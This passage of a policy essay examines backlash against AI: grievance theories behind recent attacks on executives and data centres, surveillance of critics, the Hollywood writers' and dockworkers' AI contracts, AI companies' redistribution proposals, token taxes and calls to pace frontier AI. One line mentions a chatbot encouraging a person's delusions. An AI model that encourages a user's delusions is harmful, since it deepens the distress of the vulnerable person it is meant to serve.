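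Veilleux-Lepage sorts the grievances that AI creates differently. He separates the economic order, which includes lost jobs and the burdens of living near a data centre, from the power of states and institutions, which includes surveillance, automated warfare and the failure to regulate. His remaining category covers harm to personal and social life, such as loneliness or a chatbot that encourages someone's delusions. He adds an explanation of how any of these could lead to violence, which he calls the accountability gap. It works roughly as follows:

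1. An automated system harms someone, for example by rejecting a disabled man's claim for benefits.
2. Nobody clearly made the decision. The official who sent the letter did not choose the result, and the engineers who designed the software had never heard of him.
3. He appeals and complains but gets nowhere, and comes to believe that no official channel will help.
4. His anger turns to people and buildings he can see and connect with AI, such as a company's chief executive or a data centre.

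He thinks speed makes this worse, because courts, unions and legislatures take years to adapt while AI spreads in months. He also blames the way technology executives talk. At a panel discussion in July, he said that "AI evangelism", his term for presenting AI as inevitable and all-transforming, can leave vulnerable people feeling that they have no way to object.

Veilleux-Lepage does not claim that such grievances are enough to make someone violent. Hundreds of millions of people have them, but only a handful are suspected of acting on them. Something else, such as illness, isolation or an extremist group, has to explain why those few did.

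### How well the explanations fit

The cases with a reasonably clear motive can be sorted, with some guesswork, into both sets of categories:

| Case | Reported motive | Lubrano's kind of grievance | Veilleux-Lepage's area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's home, San Francisco | Human extinction | Existential | States and institutions |
| Councillor's house, Indianapolis | A local data centre | Material | Economic order |
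| Data centre site, Meudon | Surveillance and war | Unclear | States and institutions |
| Power cables, Berlin | Fossil fuels and AI's use of electricity | Existential | Economic order |
| Sites in Pisa and central France | Military research and arms | Unclear | States and institutions |
| Alleged plot, Rome | Destroying technological society | Existential and ontological | Unclear |

Fear of extinction falls under states and institutions in Veilleux-Lepage's scheme because people who hold it believe governments are failing to restrain AI in time. His categories suit attacks over war and surveillance better than Lubrano's three kinds, which fit them only loosely. However, both schemes are so broad that nearly any attack would fit somewhere, so it is little evidence for either that most cases do. Displaced workers are prominent in both schemes, but none appear in the table.

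The two best-known American cases offer only weak support for the more specific claim of an accountability gap, because in both the alleged grievance was against an identifiable person for something he had done. Whoever fired at Gibson's house knew who had backed the data centre, because Gibson had done so publicly a few days earlier. Altman runs one of the companies building the technology that the suspect feared, so the suspect did not need to find a substitute target.

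The idea of an accountability gap works better for people who lose work. When an employer stops advertising for junior analysts, nobody is dismissed, and a graduate who cannot find a job has no particular person to confront. Online calls to destroy data centres before they destroy livelihoods fit this pattern, as do factory workers who lost ground to robots and blamed immigrants. But those workers mostly expressed their anger by voting, so the gap may explain whom people blame better than it explains who becomes violent.

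In *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, a review for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, McCabe (2026) considers whether the attacks are the start of something larger by examining the violence so far and the history of how new terrorist causes emerge. A few early attacks can lead to a campaign or to little more. In Mexico and South America, a network called Individualists Tending Towards the Wild began attacking scientists and technology companies in 2011. It claimed 48 attacks, including a murder, and then largely faded. In Britain, people destroyed about 90 mobile phone masts in 2020 after a false story spread that 5G signals caused Covid-19.

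HSToday's *The Three-Vector Problem in Counterterrorism and Targeted Violence Prevention* says it may be too early to speak of an organised anti-AI movement that uses violence. Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* warns that the April attacks in Indianapolis and San Francisco do not show that one exists. Imitation may be a greater danger than an organised movement. Lubrano reports that Moreno-Gama had called for "Luigi'ing" technology executives, a reference to Luigi Mangione, who was charged with killing the health insurance executive Brian Thompson in December 2024. In an Emerson College poll taken a week after that killing, 41% of voters under 30 called it completely or somewhat acceptable. Approving of a killing in a survey is very different from committing one, but such widespread approval could encourage someone already close to acting.

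### Treating critics as suspects

The authorities have reason to take the violence seriously, because a councillor who is shot at over a planning vote may vote differently next time, or resign, leaving residents without a representative they could have voted out. AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change*, which summarises a Guardian report, says AI firms have hired counter-terrorism experts and that the FBI has promised to prosecute attackers.

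The law enforcement response could easily spread from attackers to critics. WIRED's *US law enforcement warns of "anti-tech extremism" as AI hatred grows* describes more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and regional intelligence centres. WIRED says the reports show a national shift towards monitoring a new and worryingly broad category of people and activities. The shift followed a presidential memorandum that directed the Justice Department to target people with "anti-capitalism" and other beliefs, and a counter-terrorism strategy that named left-wing extremists as a top priority.

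Lubrano and Veilleux-Lepage warn that this could produce more of the violence it is meant to prevent. If a woman spoke against a data centre at a public hearing and later learned that the police had opened a file on her, she would see that lawful objection carries a risk, and anyone who had told her that the authorities served the technology companies would seem to have been right. Lubrano also objects to treating the violence as a purely left-wing problem, because far-right groups and people with no clear ideology have attacked technology too.

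The best historical support for the warning comes from the movements against nuclear power. The sociologist Dieter Rucht compared several countries and found that governments that talked to opponents early and made concessions avoided the worst escalation. In France, police killed one protester and wounded more than 100 others at a demonstration against the Superphénix reactor in 1977, and some activists turned to sabotage. The comparison may give conciliatory governments a little too much credit, since moderate movements are easier to negotiate with. Even so, it provides no evidence that surveillance of peaceful opponents would have prevented escalation in the other countries.

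A state that learns to monitor opponents of data centres over the next few years will have the same surveillance tools if office workers later organise over jobs lost to AI.

Veilleux-Lepage rejects the complaint that regulating AI would reward extremists. In July, The National reported that he defended New York's newly announced moratorium on building data centres while the state studies their effects on water and the environment. He argued that such a pause narrows the accountability gap by giving people somebody to hold responsible. A pause would probably do little for a person in a psychotic episode, but it might do more for the much larger number of people who are angry and still willing to attend a hearing.

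### What opponents have won

Opponents have won the power to block data centres locally. Companies have abandoned or postponed projects worth many billions of dollars, and after November 2026 few councillors can assume that approving one is politically safe. New York's pause is the most notable state-level success, but Aliaga observed that efforts to slow construction before the election had either been temporary or "struggled to advance". Opponents did not win a national halt or slowdown in 2026, though Nicol Turner Lee and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution think the election may lead to more policy changes.

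Lawful opposition achieved nearly all of this, and violence produced no comparable gain. The Indianapolis shooting came after the council member had declared his support, and OpenAI kept developing AI after the attack on Altman's home.

Refusing a data centre gives residents control over their water, their landscape and perhaps their electricity bills, but much less control over AI. The company can usually build in another county, state or country and sell the same service everywhere, so a town's refusal doesn't protect its bookkeepers from automation. Refusals could affect AI as a whole only if enough places made them at once. Aliaga expects the resistance to bring longer negotiations, higher costs and further delays. These would slow displacement a little if they made computing power scarcer or more expensive.

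Unlike a strike, this kind of leverage works even if nobody needs people's labour. A retired farmer with a vote on a zoning board can obstruct a data centre as effectively as an electrician can. But residents have this power only while the law lets local governments decide, and a state legislature or Congress could take it away. AI companies have already tried to limit what lower levels of government can do. The writer Brian Merchant reports that OpenAI joined a lobbying campaign for a ten-year federal ban on state AI laws. Such a ban would not necessarily cover planning decisions, but the argument that local objections should not hold up a national priority could apply to them too.

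## Bargains meant to keep people in control

Since 2023, American screenwriters and dockworkers have won contracts for their own industries that address two questions local votes on data centres do not settle: who receives the income from AI and who decides how employers use it. AI companies, economists and campaigners have proposed broader settlements for everyone else.

Such a settlement may not replace the income people lose, or it may give them a say that somebody can later take away. A right to approve new machines, for example, gives workers influence but provides no income to someone who has already lost a job.

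### The Hollywood writers' contract

In 2023 the Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union for American film and television writers, asked the studios to promise not to use AI to write or rewrite scripts. Vice reports that the studios refused and offered annual meetings about new technology instead. The writers went on strike for 148 days. The contract they won, which the WGA (2023) summarised for its members, has four provisions on AI:

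- Studios may not use AI to write or rewrite scripts. Text produced by AI also does not count as source material, as a novel would, so a studio cannot use it to reduce a writer's credit or rights.
- Writers may use AI if the company agrees, but the company cannot make them use it.
- A company must tell writers if it gives them material that AI produced.
- The union keeps the right to argue that the contract or the law forbids companies to train AI on writers' work.

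Another clause, which does not mention AI, may protect more jobs. Studios must now hire at least six writers for a series of 13 or more episodes, unless one person writes every episode. Without this rule, a studio could obey the ban on AI scripts and still employ fewer people, because a writer who used AI for research and outlines might do the work of two.

The union's members approved a new contract in April 2026, with 90% in favour. According to the WGA (2026), it keeps the 2023 protections until May 2030. It also requires companies to notify the union if they license scripts to train commercial AI systems, and lets the union ask for a discussion, including about payment. This is closer to the annual meetings the studios first offered than to a veto, because a company can still license the scripts if the union objects.

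The 2026 negotiations were largely about health insurance. The industry had shrunk, so there were fewer jobs, and more writers were relying on coverage they had earned in better years. The companies agreed to put another $280 million into the health fund, but writers will pay more for their insurance and have to earn about $7,000 more a year to qualify. The union does not blame AI for the contraction. Still, the contraction shows a limit of the 2023 clauses, which restrict who may write a script but cannot make a studio commission one.

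The contract protects the income of writers who have work and, until it expires, gives them a say in how AI is used. They won this because the studios could not replace them in 2023. If AI can write popular television by 2030, another strike would hurt the studios less, and they could insist on removing the AI clauses.

### The East Coast dockworkers' contract

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts, stopped work for three days in October 2024, its first coastwide strike since 1977. Employers quickly agreed to raise wages by 62% over six years, but the two sides did not settle automation until January, a week before another strike was due. By then Donald Trump, the president-elect, had publicly backed the union. Nearly 99% of members voted for the contract, according to the ILA's *Rank-and-File Members of International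 Longshoremen’s Association At Atlantic and Gulf Coast Ports* (2025).

The text, published by the employers' group USMX, bans fully automated terminals and cargo equipment until 30 September 2030. "Fully automated" means "devoid of human interaction", so the ban does not cover a crane that does most of its work alone. For other new technology that affects jobs, the employer has to go through these steps:

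1. The employer notifies the union, and they have 120 days to agree locally on how many people will work with the machine.
2. If they cannot agree, a committee with equal numbers from each side has 30 days to settle the matter.
3. If the committee fails, an arbitrator decides, and the decision is binding.

The union can therefore delay partial automation and bargain over it, but an arbitrator can allow it against the union's wishes. An employer who breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day, and the union may stop work if the employer will not admit the violation. Under the 1960 West Coast agreement, by contrast, the union risked a daily penalty for stopping work. The current West Coast contract still favours employers on this point. The PMA's *Technology Automation Fact Sheet* (2025) quotes a clause forbidding any "interference by the Union" with their right to use labour-saving devices.

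The East Coast contract also requires at least one operator for each new yard crane while the cranes are serving ships and lorries at once. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* describes how employers can otherwise assign several cranes to one person. At a terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, cranes move part of the way by themselves, and workers lift and place the containers by video. Cranes already in place can keep working as before.

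Dockworkers also receive a share of the savings from an earlier technology, the shipping container. Since 1960 shippers have paid royalties on containers that union members did not pack or unpack, and the money tops up wages and pays for health care. Employers had begun keeping half of the royalties above a certain tonnage, until the union had enough bargaining power to end that practice in the new contract. The royalties go to people who still work on the docks, and by the ILA's count, containers helped to cut the workforce in the port of New York and New Jersey from 50,000 to 4,500.

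The contract soon led to a dispute in Virginia, where the union sued the state's port authority in August 2025, alleging that automated cranes had gone into operation at Norfolk without consultation. The authority replied that the contract did not bind it, because a separate operating company employed the dockworkers. Chirls reports in *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation* that a judge dismissed the case in February 2026, mainly on technical grounds, and that the union can file it again. If the authority is right, a public body can own the cranes while the contract binds only the operating company, which does not control them.

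The union's president, Harold Daggett, does not seem to think the matter is settled. In August 2026 he urged members to move containers faster, because the contract was costing employers "a ton of money" and they would look for any reason to automate (ILA's *With Labor Day Fast Approaching in September* (2026)). The union has used its bargaining power to raise pay, which gives employers more reason to automate. By the end of the contract, replacing a dockworker with a machine will save 62% more in wages than it would have at the start.

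### What the AI companies have offered

Most workers facing AI cannot close a port. For them, the most detailed offers have come from the companies that build the technology.

In April 2026, OpenAI published a paper proposing taxes on automated labour, a public wealth fund and trials of a four-day week (Cabili, 2026, *OpenAI calls for robot taxes and a public wealth fund*). AI companies would provide some of the fund's initial money, and citizens would receive dividends. Welfare payments would rise automatically when conditions got worse. Sam Altman called the paper a starting point rather than a prescription (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund*).

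The four-day week would turn higher productivity into free time instead of lay-offs. Suppose an office has 40 people who each work 40 hours a week, and AI lets them do 25% more in an hour. The office could produce as much as before by either dismissing eight people or keeping all 40 on full pay and cutting their week to 32 hours. The shorter week would cost the employer the same as before AI, but dismissing eight people would be cheaper, so few firms are likely to choose the shorter week unless a law, a union or a shortage of staff pushes them to. The policy also works only while the office still needs people.

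Anthropic's *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025) collected nine groups of ideas from outside researchers, which the company did not necessarily endorse. Some suit almost any future, such as paying employers $10,000 a year for each trainee. If AI caused substantial job losses, options included taxes on AI use and "automation adjustment assistance", modelled on an American programme that retrains and supports workers who lose their jobs to imports. The designers of the new programme suggested starting with about $700 million a year. If unemployment rose by two percentage points, the level at which Andrew Hall expects a backlash, that would be roughly $200 for each additional unemployed person. The programme would then need to expand, and the designers included ways to do this. For more extreme disruption, the paper considered national wealth funds with stakes in AI companies.

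By June 2026 Anthropic was making recommendations of its own and had said it was willing to help pay for them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* ties each response to the severity of unemployment:

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Larger investment accounts for citizens, retraining, and insurance against lower wages in a new job |
| About 10% | Bigger unemployment benefits, help for particular industries, and incentives for firms to automate gradually |
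| Unprecedented | New taxes, and possibly a basic income, wealth funds or shared ownership of companies |

Unemployment was 4.3% at the time, according to Fortune (2026). It later fell as people left the labour force, so a trigger based on unemployment alone would have been further from being met. Anthropic recognises the problem and wants governments to watch wages, labour force participation and the labour share as well.

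The order of the measures is more troubling. People would be most able to insist on a share of AI companies while employers and the state still needed them, yet the framework delays the broadest forms of shared ownership until people might have lost most of that leverage. The investment accounts are an exception, since they would grow early. Neither company's offer would let workers refuse a machine, which the dockworkers can do for a few months and the writers can do until 2030.

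### Can the people who cause the harm write the settlement?

In his Free Systems essay, Hall argues that the companies' offers will not work, however sincere they are. Americans won their major social reforms through political conflict, and Britain's post-war welfare state followed wartime mobilisation and mass labour organisation. He compares the companies' terms to a settlement offer in a negotiation that has not begun, and doubts that the public would accept them from the firms responsible for the disruption. If large numbers of people lost their jobs, he expects they would want much more than a 32-hour week. They might demand bans on AI in whole industries, much higher taxes, or a rule that employers need workers' consent to automate.

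The dockworkers' and writers' strikes support his argument, since both won better terms than employers had offered beforehand. Bismarck's social insurance is a partial counterexample, because he designed it himself and it lasted. But he was responding to a movement he feared, and the program gave German workers pensions and sickness pay rather than control of the government. An offer from above may replace income quite well without giving people more power.

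Hall would rather have the companies share data on how AI affects jobs, so that people have good information when the time comes to bargain. He also suggests that companies commit now to sharing profits and compensating displaced workers if unemployment reaches a set level. OpenAI and Anthropic propose similar triggers, which have the same weakness. Somebody has to measure how many jobs AI has destroyed, and a company that would owe billions if the number passed a threshold would have a strong reason to dispute it.

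His advice to wait until the public is ready to negotiate is also risky. The dockworkers could demand limits on cranes because they still operated them.

### Taxing AI by the token

Many of these proposals need new funding, because governments now rely heavily on taxing wages. Irwin and colleagues propose taxing tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write and that AI companies usually charge for. A company that sold $1 million of taxable tokens would owe $100,000 at a 10% rate. The money would go to the country where the customer used the AI, so Greece or Argentina could collect it without having an AI industry.

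The proposed tax would apply only to final consumption, not to what businesses buy from each other. Economists often favour this because taxing business purchases discourages investment. But a firm that replaces its bookkeepers with AI is making a business purchase, so the tax as described would not apply, while a student who pays for help with an essay would be taxed. The tax might raise a lot of money, but it would do little to make human workers cheaper relative to AI, which is one of the usual reasons for taxing robots.

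Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax law soon, before they come to depend on AI for revenue and lose their reasons to look after citizens. They also suggest collecting the tax only once AI profits are very large, to avoid holding back innovation. Parliament could do both by passing the law now with a high profit threshold. However, a later parliament would have less reason to look after citizens and could repeal the law.

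Companies could evade the tax by under-reporting tokens or concealing the text a model generates while working out an answer. The proposal relies on cloud companies, which rent out the computers, to keep an independent count. If that count were unreliable, the tax office would charge a standard amount for that type of model, and as a last resort auditors could inspect the AI company's systems. Irwin and colleagues admit that the technical problems with the count and the standard rate are unsolved, so for now only the inspections would work. The count would also be less independent where one company owns both the cloud and the model. If a business ran a freely available model on its own machines, there would be no seller to tax, and finding the business might require an international register of advanced chips.

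Competition between countries is another obstacle. A company cannot avoid the tax by moving its data centres, because the customer's country collects it. But the United States threatened tariffs against European countries that taxed digital services, most of which were American, and it could do so again. Irwin and colleagues think a large group of countries acting together could resist such pressure better than a single country.

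A computation tax would be easier to audit, but they prefer a token tax because developers keep making models more efficient. If a model came to need half as much computation to build the same website, a computation tax would raise half as much, although the model displaced just as much work. They say revenue from a token tax would hold steady. Yet their tax is a percentage of the price, so if competition led developers to pass the savings on to customers and the price halved, the revenue would halve too. A fixed charge per token would avoid this.

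### A payment or a share

Governments could use the money to pay everyone a basic income or to give everyone a stake in the economy. Suppose Ana receives a basic income of $12,000 a year, while Ben owns $300,000 in shares that pay 4%, or $12,000, a year.

A new government that needs to save money can cut Ana's payment by a quarter in its first budget, leaving her with $9,000. If it instead left the payment unchanged while prices rose by 3% a year, after ten years the payment would buy only what $8,900 buys today. To take as much from Ben, the government would have to tax his dividends or seize some of his shares. Other shareholders, including rich and influential ones, would fight a law that threatened their property too.

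Ben takes risks that Ana does not. If profits halve, he may receive only $6,000. He could also sell his shares to pay a debt and lose the income from them. A law against selling would protect him from that, but it would also limit his ownership of the shares.

The greatest difficulty is the cost. Paying $12,000 a year to each of roughly 270 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year. Giving each of them $300,000 in shares would take about $81 trillion at once. Governments could start with smaller stakes, but a stake of $10,000 would take about 50 years to reach $300,000 if the dividends were reinvested and the investment grew by 7% a year. Ownership could protect people only if it began long before they needed it, or if they already held shares when the companies' value rose very fast.

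The investment accounts that Anthropic wants to enlarge come closest to Ben's position. For now they can hold only index funds, which spread money across many listed companies. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public in June 2026, so these funds may eventually include them.

A public wealth fund is somewhere between the two. Citizens would benefit from the profits, but the state would own the shares, and a government could suspend the dividend or spend the money on something else. A government would find it harder to take the money if each citizen had a named account in the fund.

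Owning shares is a better way to secure an income than to gain influence over a company. Ben's shares may carry votes, but $300,000 is a trivial part of a company worth a trillion dollars, and if he holds them through an index fund, its managers usually vote on his behalf. Citizens might have real influence if they could elect representatives to vote all their shares as a block. Neither company's published summary of its plan proposes this.

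### Whether redistribution makes people dependent

Kulveit and colleagues warned that people who live on public money depend on the state. A government that relied on token taxes would in turn depend on AI companies' sales, so it would have good reason to protect those sales even when voters wanted to restrict them.

This is a serious objection to some forms of redistribution, but a poor reason to reject redistribution altogether. People with no wages and no public support would still depend on others, whether relatives, charities or the owners of machines. Unlike them, a government has to face elections, which give people some control over it as long as elections still matter.

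The objection is more useful for choosing between designs. A payment that officials can stop for one person, as the authorities in Marienthal could, gives them power over that person. An equal payment to everyone is harder to use as a threat, because cutting it angers the whole country at once. Shares held in people's own names leave officials even less discretion. A government could also avoid relying on AI companies by taxing many things, including land and consumption in general, so that no single industry could gain power over it by threatening its revenue.

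### Keeping some work for people

Both union contracts reserve some work for humans, but mainly to protect the people who do it. Whittlestone wanted to reserve jobs to keep power in human hands. Treating a judge's job as more important than a translator's makes sense if some jobs let people stop something terrible, but not if the only aim is to spare workers hardship. She added that voters might support such bans more readily if they believed humanity's control over the world was at stake.

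On this reasoning, the jobs to reserve for people are those in which a refusal would matter, such as those of soldiers, judges, election officials and electricity grid engineers. But requiring a person to be present would not be enough. A judge who had to approve 400 machine-written verdicts a day would have about a minute for each, and would soon be signing them unread. To keep her power, she would need time, training, and protection from dismissal when she disagreed. These safeguards cost money, and countries without them would have cheaper courts and perhaps stronger armies. Bans on automated weapons would therefore be much harder to keep without an international agreement than bans on automated judges.

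Reserved jobs also would not give most people a say. If one adult in fifty held such a job, the other 49 would have to trust that person to refuse on everyone's behalf. Jobholders might instead use their position to win privileges, as full members of the West Coast dockworkers' union did at the expense of the B men. Filling the jobs by lottery for short terms, as many countries do with juries, would spread the power more widely.

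### Slowing the technology down

All of these arrangements would be easier to set up if AI advanced more slowly. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research, in which AI systems help to build their successors. The signatories were using the bargaining power they have because the companies still need them to do this research. They may lose that power if the automation they fear goes ahead.

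Anthropic called in June for governments to have the authority to block dangerous systems. In November Dario Amodei set out a fuller plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants the law to require risk assessments and outside testing, to place evaluators inside the leading laboratories, and to let the government stop risky training. A laboratory with a much stronger model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. He does not support a general pause.

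The plan is aimed at dangerous systems rather than lost jobs, and it would replace nobody's income. The delay would also be modest. For a company that went through five such generations, waits of 90 days would add about 15 months in total, which is enough time to pass a law or renegotiate a contract but not to build up a meaningful stake for every citizen. The power to block training would matter more, since it would let elected governments directly refuse a technology. Voters would share in that power only to the extent that they could hold the officials who used it accountable.

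Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". This means companies bending regulation to their own advantage, for example by supporting rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic is a leading company and would gain from rules that made it harder to catch up. But the requirements are for companies at the frontier, and the waiting period would delay Anthropic's own next model. Whether the charge is fair will depend on details such as who designs the tests, who pays the evaluators, and whether the government can tighten the rules when the companies object.
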